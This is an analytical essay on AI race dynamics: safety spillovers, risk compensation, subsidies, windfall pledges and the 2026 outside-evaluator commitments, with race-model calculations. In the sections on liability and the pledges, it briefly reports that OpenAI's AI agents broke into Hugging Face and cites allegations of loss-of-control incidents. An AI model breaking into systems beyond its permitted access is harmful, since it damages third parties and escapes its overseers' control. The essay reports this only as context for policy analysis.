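A cautious lab can make a race safer even if no rival slows down or copies its behaviour. If it publishes a method for making AI systems safer, whichever lab wins can use it. A safety spillover is a reduction in the risk from rivals' systems that comes from research those rivals did not fund.

### A lab that doesn't need to win

Sharing safety research with rivals is probably the best argument for founding a cautious lab, because it doesn't depend on the lab's chance of winning. In the break-even test, a newcomer that made the incumbents hurry had to win often enough to make up for the harm. Suppose again that the incumbents' risk is 20% and rises to 25% when the newcomer arrives. If the newcomer's published research cuts the 25% risk by a fifth, it falls back to 20%. The newcomer has then done no harm overall, even if it never wins, and any further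 reduction is a gain.

The argument also works when systems from losing labs can cause a disaster. In that version of the second worked example, a slow entrant raised each incumbent's risk from 33.3% to 35.5%, and its entry would have helped only if that risk had fallen below 30.5%. Research that removed 15% of each incumbent's risk would have been enough.

A research institute could publish safety work too, without adding a competitor. The argument therefore supports a new lab only if the research needs frontier models that an institute couldn't get. Anthropic says some safety research does.

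### Who pays for research that everyone can use?

Suppose a research project costs 30 and saves each of five labs 10 in expected losses. It is worth 50 to the labs together but only 10 to the lab that funds it, so no lab will fund it alone.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives two reasons to expect this problem in AI safety. Economists find that spillovers are more common for intangible assets, such as algorithms, than for other assets, and AI safety research is mostly intangible. Exploratory research also has a large upfront fixed cost. When more firms divide a market, each has fewer sales to protect and so less reason to pay that cost. A cautious newcomer could therefore weaken incumbents' reasons to do such research, even while doing its own. The evidence from other industries is thin, though. One study found that firms in more concentrated industries invested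 more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted it.

The shortage probably doesn't affect all safety research equally. Companies have worked hard on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and it remains central to their products. Trout expects a shortage of more exploratory research, such as work on systems that are safe by design or come with mathematical guarantees. A cautious lab adds most by doing research its rivals would have left undone. If it only refines methods they already use, they might soon have made the same improvements themselves.

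A cautious lab, one that fears disaster much more than defeat, also has a motive its rivals may lack for giving away its safety methods. In the precipice model, a team values each point of safety in a rival's winning system at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. This value is zero at full enmity (e = 1) and 0.9 at e = 0.1. The lab still has to find the money to develop the methods.

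Trout proposes requiring the leading developers to buy catastrophe insurance, preferably from a single mutual insurer they own together. The insurer could then fund research that benefits them all. American car insurers already fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. But an insurer has little reason to fund speculative methods that don't apply to its customers' existing products, so Trout still considers public grants essential. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund Trout's research.

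### What a published method leaves out

Another lab may be unable to reproduce a result from a paper alone, because some of the skill comes from experience that researchers never write down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that labs can exchange expertise more deeply by working together directly than through an industry body. They could test each other's models, tell each other about accidents and near-misses, or share computing power for safety work. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has a voluntary arrangement for sharing information but has published few details about it.

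Companies may avoid closer contact because they fear antitrust action. In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear can stop useful cooperation, and proposes new legislation and official guidance to protect such cooperation. Publishing a paper carries less legal risk than a private exchange between competitors, but it passes on less practical skill.

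A fix for one model's particular mistakes may be useless for another lab's model that was trained differently. More general results can help everyone, but a company has the least reason to fund them because its rivals benefit as much as it does.

Labs may not adopt even a method that works everywhere if it makes their AI much less useful. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes the loss of usefulness as one important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, though perhaps not the main one. Such methods may also spread unevenly. If only the more careful labs adopt one and it slows them down, publishing it could help a less careful lab take the lead.

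### When rivals use the gift to go faster

A safety method that doesn't slow labs down may still fail to make the race safer, because labs can respond by taking less care in other ways. The next calculation is new, and nobody has reviewed it. It uses the precipice model with public information, where the leader's safety is ∆/e, its lead divided by enmity. It adds a cautious lab that gives every team a safety improvement of size δ, which slows nobody down.

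Suppose that the gift adds δ to each team's safety. As in the earlier example of a free discovery, both teams then give up δ of their own precautions, and the leader keeps some of the gift only if the second team runs out of precautions to give up. The result is

total safety = the larger of ∆/e and ∆ + δ, up to 1.

A gift might instead remove a fraction δ of the risk that remains after a team's own precautions. A team whose own safety is s then has a total of δ + (1 − δ)s. To overtake, the second team still has to cut its own safety to ∆ below the leader's, but its total safety is now only (1 − δ)∆ lower than the leader's. The result becomes

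total safety = the larger of (1 − δ)∆/e and δ + (1 − δ)∆.

With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader starts with a safety of 0.6 and a risk of 40%. If a gift removed a fifth of that risk and nobody reacted, the risk would fall to 32%. When the teams react, the leader's total safety falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the risk rises to 52%.

The shared safety research makes cutting precautions less dangerous. If the second team cuts enough precautions to overtake the leader, its safety now falls by 0.24 instead of 0.3, because the research prevents a fifth of the extra failures. That makes overtaking more attractive. To stay ahead, the leader reduces its own precautions from 0.6 to 0.35, which lowers safety by more than the research raises it. The offset, the share of the safety gain that competitors undo by reducing precautions, is 250%.

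| Size of gift (δ) | Gift adds δ: risk if nobody reacts | Gift adds δ: risk when teams react | Gift removes a fraction δ: risk if nobody reacts | Gift removes a fraction δ: risk when teams react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 40% | 36% | 46% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 40% | 32% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 40% | 28% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 12% | 21% |

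In the last column, a gift makes the race safer only if it removes more than 43% of the remaining risk.

The effect of a gift of safety research depends heavily on enmity, because at full enmity the second team has no precautions to give up. Averaged over random draws with two teams, µ = 2 and full enmity, a gift that removes a fifth of the remaining risk lowers the overall risk from 42% to 33%. At an enmity of 0.5, the same gift raises it from 23% to 26%. A gift that adds 0.2 to the safety level lowers the risk in both cases, to 28% at full enmity and 21% at 0.5. Free safety research can therefore help bitter rivals and harm milder ones, although the race between bitter rivals remains more dangerous.

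Modeling Cooperation reports that risk can also rise in the safety-performance tradeoff model that Robert Trager and four co-authors developed. This happens only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular rule for deciding who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions restrictive and the result highly unlikely in practice.

The rule for winning also matters in the precipice model, but a gift of safety research can lower safety even when the highest score doesn't always win. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' contest with luck, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the teams' scores. Two equally capable teams with full enmity and m = 6 each choose a safety of 0.33. A gift that removes a fifth of the remaining risk lowers their total safety to 0.27.

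In the second worked example, where the chance of winning depended on the ratio of the labs' speeds, two labs each put a third of their resources into speed, and whichever won had a 33% risk. If a published method halves the risk at any given speed, both labs double their speed and the risk is still 33%. Their chances of winning are also unchanged, because neither has gained on the other. A method that takes a fixed amount off the risk at every speed works better. The labs still speed up, but this cancels only a third of the reduction, because extra speed is as dangerous as before.

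### A partial offset in Gan's model

In Gan's takeoff model, labs usually offset only part of the gain from more productive safety research. Safety knowledge builds up over time and lowers the hazard at every later level of capability. The safety yield is the rate at which research produces this knowledge. At the baseline yield, a year of research reduces later hazards to 36% of what they would otherwise be. A yield 25% higher reduces them to 27%. Gan raises the yield for every lab at once, as a steady flow of widely useful published research might.

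| Safety yield, compared with the baseline | Risk if labs stay at 50% research | Research share when labs race | Risk when labs race | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 86% | 95% | 89% | – |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

A yield 25% above the baseline would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their speed. But they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%.

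The labs' response is fairly mild because a higher yield has two opposing effects on the value of waiting. The labs learn more in each extra month, but less danger is left to remove. These effects nearly cancel at racing speed, where a 10% higher yield lowers the value of a month by 2%. At the much slower pace of a common rule, the same increase lowers that value by 33%. When the yield rises by a quarter, a common rule therefore also lets the labs speed up, from 0.06% to 0.22% research, but the risk still falls from 5.8% to 4.9%.

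If safety research starts out less productive, improving it can even slow the labs down. At three quarters of the baseline yield, the labs put 95% of their compute into capability research and the risk is 89%. Raising the yield to the baseline would lower the risk to 81% if they kept that share the same. But the labs, which had little to gain from waiting at the lower yield, now gain enough from it that they cut the share to 50%, and the risk falls to 75%.

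Better methods can also add as much safety knowledge as a large increase in compute. In Gan's model, half of the baseline learning needs no compute of its own, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that a lab gives to safety. A lab that raises this share from 5% to 25% therefore learns only about 1.6 times as fast. A published method that made safety research 60% more productive would add about as much knowledge without taking compute from other work.

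In an illustrative scenario where each lab adds its own hazard, the risk is about 56% with two racing labs and 75% with three. Interpolating between the rows of the table suggests that the third lab's published research would have to raise every lab's safety yield by roughly 60% to bring the risk back to 56%. A newcomer that limited its own speed could contribute less and still offset the risk it adds.

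### When labs keep the gain

People who wear seat belts or bicycle helmets may take more risks, which is known as risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation says this usually reduces the benefit of safety equipment without eliminating it.

Labs can't compensate in this way if they are already going as fast as possible. A commenter on the forum post *Notes on risk compensation* argues that this may be the case, because compensation requires "meaningful restraint" and the commenter doubts that anyone is holding back much out of concern for safety. If the commenter is right, safety research reduces risk as its supporters expect.

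Contrary to a common intuition, such research helps most in a reckless industry. Labs that have no speed left to gain by dropping precautions keep the whole safety improvement, while careful labs can offset some of it by taking fewer precautions. But a reckless lab may also be less willing to adopt a method that requires any sacrifice, so the method has to be easy to adopt as well as effective.

A safety improvement can also affect whether a lab releases a system. Suppose a lab will accept a 10% risk of disaster, and its new system has a 15% risk, so the lab keeps it switched off. If published research then cuts the risk to 9%, the lab releases the system, and the public's risk from it rises from zero to 9%. The research would still be a clear gain if the lab, or a less careful one, would have released the system anyway.

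### Cheaper compute and safety subsidies

Governments and investors can subsidize safety. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager examine what happens when labs get cheaper compute that they can use for either safety or performance. In their model, a lab's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all the labs. Higher performance also makes safety harder to achieve, and the parameter θ measures how much harder.

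Safety improves with compute at a rate set by α, and performance at a rate set by β. If a lab doubles its compute for both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds rise by 19% when θ is 0.5 and fall by 29% when θ is 2. For identical labs, cheaper compute therefore makes the race safer when θ is below α/β and more dangerous when θ is above it.

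A large enough subsidy to one lab can bring the risk as close to zero as the funder likes, because its rivals can then hardly compete and the lab can spend its cheap compute on safety. A smaller subsidy may instead raise the risk, because the lab uses it to compete harder. The result for large subsidies assumes that the lab gains nothing from performance beyond what it needs to win. If more capable systems brought in more money, the lab would keep improving them even without serious rivals.

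The model supports subsidising the more careful lab only under certain conditions. The paper measures caution by how hard a lab believes safety is to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the labs disagree strongly enough about this difficulty, it is better to subsidise the one that expects safety to be hard. If they disagree only a little, the same subsidy often makes the race more dangerous. If losing systems can also cause a disaster, even a strong disagreement doesn't guarantee that the careful lab is the better one to subsidise.

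If caution instead means expecting a disaster to do more harm, it is often better to subsidise the less worried lab. The more worried lab wouldn't have given up much safety under pressure anyway, while the other might use the extra resources to take more care.

These findings don't settle whether to fund a cautious entrant. The model has no entry or exit, and every lab in it wants the prize for winning. The paper notes that its reasoning would not apply to a lab that cared only about safety. Its conclusions also come from many numerical cases rather than general proofs. The findings do suggest that a funder should worry about how a lab will use its compute, since chips bought for safety work can also train a more capable model. A published safety method is harder to divert this way, although labs can still offset its benefits by taking more risks.

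### Publishing capability work

Some safety research also makes AI more capable, and a lab that publishes it may help its rivals catch up. In the precipice model with public information and full enmity, the risk is 60% when the leader has capability 1.0 and the follower has 0.6. If a published result raises the follower's capability by 0.2 without helping the leader, the gap halves and the risk rises to 80%.

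If the same result also gives both teams an extra 0.1 of safety, the leader's total is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the risk is 70%. So at full enmity, a publication that helps with both safety and capability lowers the risk only if it adds more to safety than it subtracts from the lead.

Gan reaches a much more favourable conclusion about openness by assuming that every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. All the labs then work from a shared frontier, so none can get ahead, and both the contest and the hazard externality disappear. If one of n labs does more research, it moves the whole industry forward by 1/n of the extra effort, so its contribution to the danger and its benefit from earlier arrival are both scaled by 1/n. The lab therefore weighs the full hazard against the full benefit, as a common rule would, and accepts another month of delay whenever the value of a month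 is at least r, the monthly discount rate.

The average research share therefore falls to 0.06% and the risk to 6%, the same as under the common rule, and the takeoff lasts 69 months instead of 18. If the labs kept separate frontiers but speed no longer affected who won the prize, they would choose a research share of 0.33% and the risk would be 12%. The hazard externality causes the remaining difference between these figures and the common rule's.

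The two models reach different conclusions about openness because they assume different things are shared. In the precipice example, the follower receives what the leader already knows, but either team can still get ahead by cutting its own safety. In Gan's case, the labs also share every later advance, so no lab gains an advantage by going faster. A single publication can therefore intensify a race, even though complete and permanent openness would end it.

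Gan gives three reasons why real publication falls short of this ideal. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start until it publishes, so part of the contest remains. With three labs, a six-month lead would raise a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 44%. Labs may also keep some research private, which gives them another reason to speed up. Finally, foreign rivals can read what the labs publish, an effect that Gan's model leaves out. Sharing research only with domestic labs would require some way to keep foreign labs from getting it.

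A cautious lab can't create this kind of openness alone. If it publishes everything while its rivals publish nothing, they can combine its findings with their own and move ahead. Even if the labs agreed to publish, each would be tempted to hold back its best results. Gan presents complete openness as a benchmark and doesn't claim that labs would maintain it without enforcement.

A lab could instead share its discoveries only with rivals that give something up. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue one other, dangerous kind of technology. The pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of leadership are high, it prevents a race only for some capability gaps. According to the summary in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, the leader has a reason to share if the two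 are not too close. A cautious lab would therefore probably need a substantial lead to make this offer, and a newcomer seldom has one.

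## Ways a cautious lab could weaken its rivals' reasons to race

A new lab that has no lead to use in bargaining can still influence its rivals if its example makes safety more advantageous. Customers, employees and regulators may start to expect the same care from the other labs, which then lose less by being safe. A lab can also make losing the race less bad for its rivals by promising to share its winnings or to help whichever lab gets ahead. In the precipice model, such promises lower enmity.

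### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company set out "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", which he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that a careful company tries to prove that "responsible practices are possible", so that market pressure leads its rivals to adopt them. The aim is not to finish a safe system before someone else finishes an unsafe one. Rivals can adopt the safety methods a careful company publishes, and they may match its practices to compete for staff. Its public analyses of risk can also improve outside oversight. Amodei claims that such a company makes everyone's AI less risky than it would be if the company didn't exist.

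Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name the practices or the companies in this account, so outsiders can't check how often that interest led to action.

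The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that job candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them. His larger objection is that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, which does more harm than good if even the best practices are far from adequate. Amodei partly agrees. He writes that a leading company can do more to improve other companies' practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

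### How large would the reward have to be?

The precipice model with public information lets us compare the two effects. This calculation is new, and nobody has reviewed it. Suppose customers, staff or regulators repay a share b of what safety costs each team in speed, so that a team's score is c − (1 − b)s instead of c − s. To overtake, the second team must then go ∆/(1 − b) below the leader's safety, instead of ∆, so the earlier rule for the leader's safety, ∆/e, becomes

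s = ∆/(e(1 − b)),

or full safety if this is above 1. The next table gives the risk of disaster at full enmity.

| Share of safety's cost repaid (b) | Gap of 0.4 | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 47% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

If a newcomer halves the gap from 0.4 to 0.2, it must raise b, the share of the cost that labs get back, from 0 to 50% to bring the risk back to 60%. If the labs were already getting back 30%, b must rise to 65%, because the share they don't get back has to shrink in the same proportion as the gap.

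Who gets the reward also matters. In the earlier example, an entrant with a capability of 0.8 and an enmity of 0.5 joins two incumbents with capabilities of 1.0 and 0.6 and full enmity.

| Who gets half the cost of safety back | Leader's safety | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.4 | 60% |
| Only the entrant | 0.27 | 73% |
| Only the leader | 0.8 | 20% |
| All three | 0.8 | 20% |

If customers reward only the entrant, it can go faster at the same level of safety. It then competes more closely with the leader, which responds by taking less care. A careful company's popularity can therefore start a race to the top only if the leading lab also expects customers or staff to reward it for becoming safer.

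### When do markets and courts reward safety?

Customers reward safety when they can recognise it and when an accident would hurt them, as in Tsoy's model of competing chatbot businesses. But a customer who pays extra for a lower risk of global catastrophe gets only a tiny part of the benefit, and would find it hard to tell which company's system was safer.

In 2019, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield compared AI with several other industries. According to Bova and colleagues, the three identified legal and economic incentives that may lead AI firms to cut corners on costly safety standards, and expected existing competition law to be too weak to prevent this on its own.

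Courts can also reward caution by making careless companies pay for the harm they cause. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation, but he doesn't think liability is enough by itself. Thezvi agrees on both points. In the precipice model, a disaster already leaves every team with nothing, so the threat of damages gives them no further reason to avoid one. Liability for smaller accidents could still help if the precautions that prevent them also prevent disasters.

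California tested this approach in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI. In July, the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported the state attorney general's allegation that this was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. If the state wins, other labs will have a clearer idea of what they could lose by being careless.

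Labs might also reward or punish one another. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds rewards and punishments to the evolutionary model in which developers copy successful players. A safe player can slow itself down to reward another safe player by speeding it up, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, or to punish an unsafe one by holding it back, perhaps by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. In several scenarios, rewards sped up development while keeping it safe, without the over-regulation that punishment can cause.

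In the model, punishment worked throughout the range where safety is better for everyone but imitation favours recklessness, if the final prize was large and the punishment brought both players to a halt. A company could hardly halt a rival's work, or accept halting its own. Rewards such as sharing staff and knowledge are more realistic, but a lab needs enough of them to spare. The model also assumes that the player who took the risk suffers the setback, so it probably understates how much encouragement safety needs when everyone shares the danger.

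### Sharing the winner's gains

The windfall clause that Bova and colleagues studied lowers effective enmity by making the winner give away part of any extremely large profits. The size of the effect depends on τ, the share of the prize that the winner donates, and on d, which measures how firms feel about the donations, from 0 (as good as winning the money themselves) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Firms then behave as if their enmity were

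e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If d is 1, the clause has no effect. At d = 0.4 and full enmity, a pledge of 62.5% halves the effective enmity, just enough to undo the harm from a newcomer that halves the gap. With a gap of 0.2, a pledge of about 87% makes the leader fully safe. The leader's expected payoff then rises from 0.2 to 0.65, even after the donation, because without the pledge it would probably have destroyed the prize. The second team's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.52.

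Firms therefore often have a selfish reason to sign, and that reason grows stronger with more competitors. If µ = 2, enmity is 0.5 and firms do not yet know who is ahead, two firms gain from pledging the entire prize when d is at most 0.42. For five firms, the limit rises to 0.67. Firms rarely want to withdraw after they learn each other's capabilities, although the leader may wish the pledge were smaller.

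The clause's weak point is enforcement. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company which has just built the most powerful technology in the world may be able to obstruct the courts that should make it pay. They also assume that the clause takes effect only after every competitor has signed.

A cautious lab achieves less if it makes the pledge alone. Suppose it leads by 0.2 and faces a rival with full enmity. If it promises 62.5% of its winnings at d = 0.4, the rival minds losing less, and the cautious lab's safety can rise from 0.2 to 0.32, rather than the 0.4 it could reach if both labs signed. If the cautious lab instead trails by 0.2, its pledge doesn't change the leader's safety.

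### Promising to stop and help

OpenAI went further in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements.

A lab that keeps this promise behaves as if it had no enmity towards the leader. Suppose three labs have capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, with full enmity. The second lab limits the leader's safety to 0.2. If the second lab steps aside, the limit rises to 0.4. If its help also adds 0.2 to the leader's capability, the limit rises to 0.6, and the risk falls from 80% to 40%. The promise reduces the risk much less if another hostile lab is just as close behind the leader.

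The leader must believe the promise before it decides how careful to be, but the charter gives it little reason to. OpenAI would judge whether a rival was sufficiently aligned and careful, and would do so when it had the most to lose by stopping. A leader may also take less care because OpenAI is close behind, and then fail to qualify for help because it isn't careful enough.

The wording was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company had published new principles in April. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reported that these omit any mention of stepping aside and imply that OpenAI will put staying competitive first if necessary. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) described the company as less concerned with artificial general intelligence than it was almost a decade earlier.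 OpenAI may not have formally withdrawn the promise, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

### Did rivals copy scaling policies?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sets out extra safeguards the company must introduce as its models reach certain levels of capability and risk. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. This is the order we would expect in a race to the top.

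Governments were also pressing labs to publish safety policies, though. Britain asked leading labs to do so before its AI summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Google DeepMind published its framework only days before the Seoul summit. Anthropic's example may have shown the other labs what a policy could look like, but we can't tell from the dates whether they would have written one anyway.

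Legislation has since made the question harder to answer. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic backed that law and similar bills in New York and Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. A careful lab can influence its rivals by supporting rules that bind them, as well as by competing for staff or customers. But the rules may require less than the example did. Thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its scaling policy.

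### The September 2026 pledges

OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators is a clearer case of copying. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the first of his two essays and called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents could do. He also argued that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk, in a passage that The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes.

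Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that this access lets others check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow the company down.

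Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the call to slow frontier AI development and said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. In a race model where the danger comes from building the system, delaying its release would do little to reduce that danger.

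Anthropic carried out much of its pledge within five weeks. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. The next table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those at OpenAI.

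| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR employees, with office space and company hardware | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Materials selected for each study; no access to internal Slack messages |
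| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not on an approved list |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question | Apollo: redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

The details about staff at Anthropic come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, and those about Slack and the approved list come from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives Apollo's other terms and also reports that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

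OpenAI's programme falls well short of employee-like access. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was a central purpose of Amodei's proposal. METR's first study covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled auditors negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more. OpenAI had recently fired Balesni and two other critics, so they aren't neutral, but the published terms support their complaint.

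OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list.

Anthropic's record has gaps too. It chooses its own evaluators and gives those other than METR less access and fewer rights to publish. Before the October announcement, both companies sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report that CNA cites.

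### Copying, regulation or shared alarm?

Altman's pledge came on the same day as Amodei's essay and used almost the same terms, so it's hard to explain without Anthropic's example. But OpenAI had already let outsiders in. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at the company after the July attack. The attack had alarmed both companies, and might have led OpenAI to invite evaluators again even without Amodei's essay.

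By November, political pressure was another possible explanation, and ITPro concluded that it had forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI said its assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord, which it had signed in late September. According to thezvi, the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. California also filed its lawsuit that week.

We can roughly separate these causes by looking at what OpenAI has delivered. So far it has provided the independent assessment set out in the accord, but not the employee-like access that Altman promised. This suggests that competition with Anthropic was enough to produce a promise, but that government pressure had more to do with what OpenAI then did. The inference is tentative because OpenAI calls its work so far a first phase. Anthropic may also have influenced the accord, which came 17 days after Amodei's essay and, according to Amodei,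 advocated similar steps.

Even if OpenAI did copy Anthropic, the episode is weak evidence about newcomers, because by September 2026 Anthropic was one of the leading labs, with far more influence over rivals than a company that has just opened. Knowing that a practice spread also isn't enough to tell how much risk it removed. Evaluators raise b only if customers, staff or regulators act on what they find, and nobody has measured b before or after the pledges.

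Amodei once relied only on setting a good example, but his November essay also proposes laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of progress. In the precipice model, a law has an advantage over a good example because it applies directly to whichever lab is leading.

According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI and Transluce have so far agreed only to the six-week pilot, but both intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks, with broader access, in early 2027. The case for a race to the top will be stronger if OpenAI grants that access after public attention has faded and goes beyond what any law or accord requires.

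## Why a lab that fears the race joins it, and whether it stays cautious

A careful lab can set an example for its rivals only by joining a race that its founders may think is dangerous. Joining can still make sense to them, because a disaster would affect them even if they stayed out. Once they are competing, though, they face the same pressures as every other lab and may become less cautious.

### Staying out does not avoid the disaster

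In the earlier case of five firms, joining the race cut a firm's expected loss from 60 to 50.4, because the risk of disaster was 60% whether or not the firm joined. UChicago Harris suggests that this reasoning helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn the public about the technology while spending heavily to build it.

The argument is weaker if the newcomer raises the risk. Joining then pays only if

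chance of winning × chance of a safe result × prize > rise in risk × loss in a disaster.

Suppose the fifth firm's arrival raises the risk from 55% to 60%. The firm gains 9.6 from its chance of the prize and loses 5 from the extra danger, so it still joins. Each of the other four firms is worse off by 8.9, and anyone outside the race who would lose 100 in a disaster is worse off by 5.

A lab that counted those losses as its own would stay out unless it expected to make the result safer. The participation argument explains why self-interested firms join a harmful race. Founders who want to protect everyone need a different justification for joining, and the relevant test for them is the break-even test.

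### Why a worse disaster may not slow the race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan models two players who have both nearly finished a powerful AI and must decide when to deploy it. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe, and the player who deployed it gets its full value, V. Otherwise both players lose D. In the winner-takes-all version, the follower gets nothing from a safe system, so the expected payoffs are

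leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The leader is better off than the follower by πV − I. The loss from a disaster doesn't affect this difference, because both players suffer it equally. A nuclear standoff is different, according to Tan, because a state that holds back can expect to survive. The damage a war would do therefore gives it a reason not to strike first.

The next table shows how valuable the system must be before deployment makes sense by each of three standards. It uses invented numbers, with π at 80% and I at 10.

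| Loss in a disaster (D) | Leading beats following | Leader expects a gain | Both players together expect a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

Tan calls the range between the second and third columns the suicide region. If D is 100 and V is 30, the leader expects to lose 6, so both players would prefer that nobody deployed. But a follower expects to lose 20, so each would rather lead. A worse disaster widens the region by raising its upper limit, while the point at which players start to deploy stays at 12.5. (The paper subtracts the limits in the wrong order when it proves this, but its formulas support the conclusion.)

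Sharing the prize can close the region. When D is 100, guaranteeing the follower 40% of a safe system's value raises the starting point from 12.5 to 62.5, the best level for the two players together. When D is 1,000, the follower's share would have to be about 49% to close the region.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q, and that both players get 0 if neither deploys. With V at 30 and D at 100, a player who holds back expects to lose 20q, so leading is better only if q is above 30%. If D is 1,000, q must be above 93%. So a worse disaster does deter a player, unless it is almost sure that its rival will deploy.

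In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a similar objection to races between nations. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but find that certainty implausible and argue that deterrence and cooperation can change what the opponent does. Fudenberg and Koh also found that a shared disaster can stop a race if firms immediately see each other stop.

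Tan allows for some of this. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival cannot deploy for a long time, the leader can weigh the danger again. But near the end of the race, the same monitoring could prompt a laggard to deploy an unsafe system before it loses.

### The Saviour's Trap

A lab may enter the race because it thinks its own system would be safer than a rival's. In Tan's model, this belief gives the lab a further reason to move early, worth D multiplied by the difference between the two systems' probabilities of being safe. Tan calls this amount the saviour premium and the situation the Saviour's Trap.

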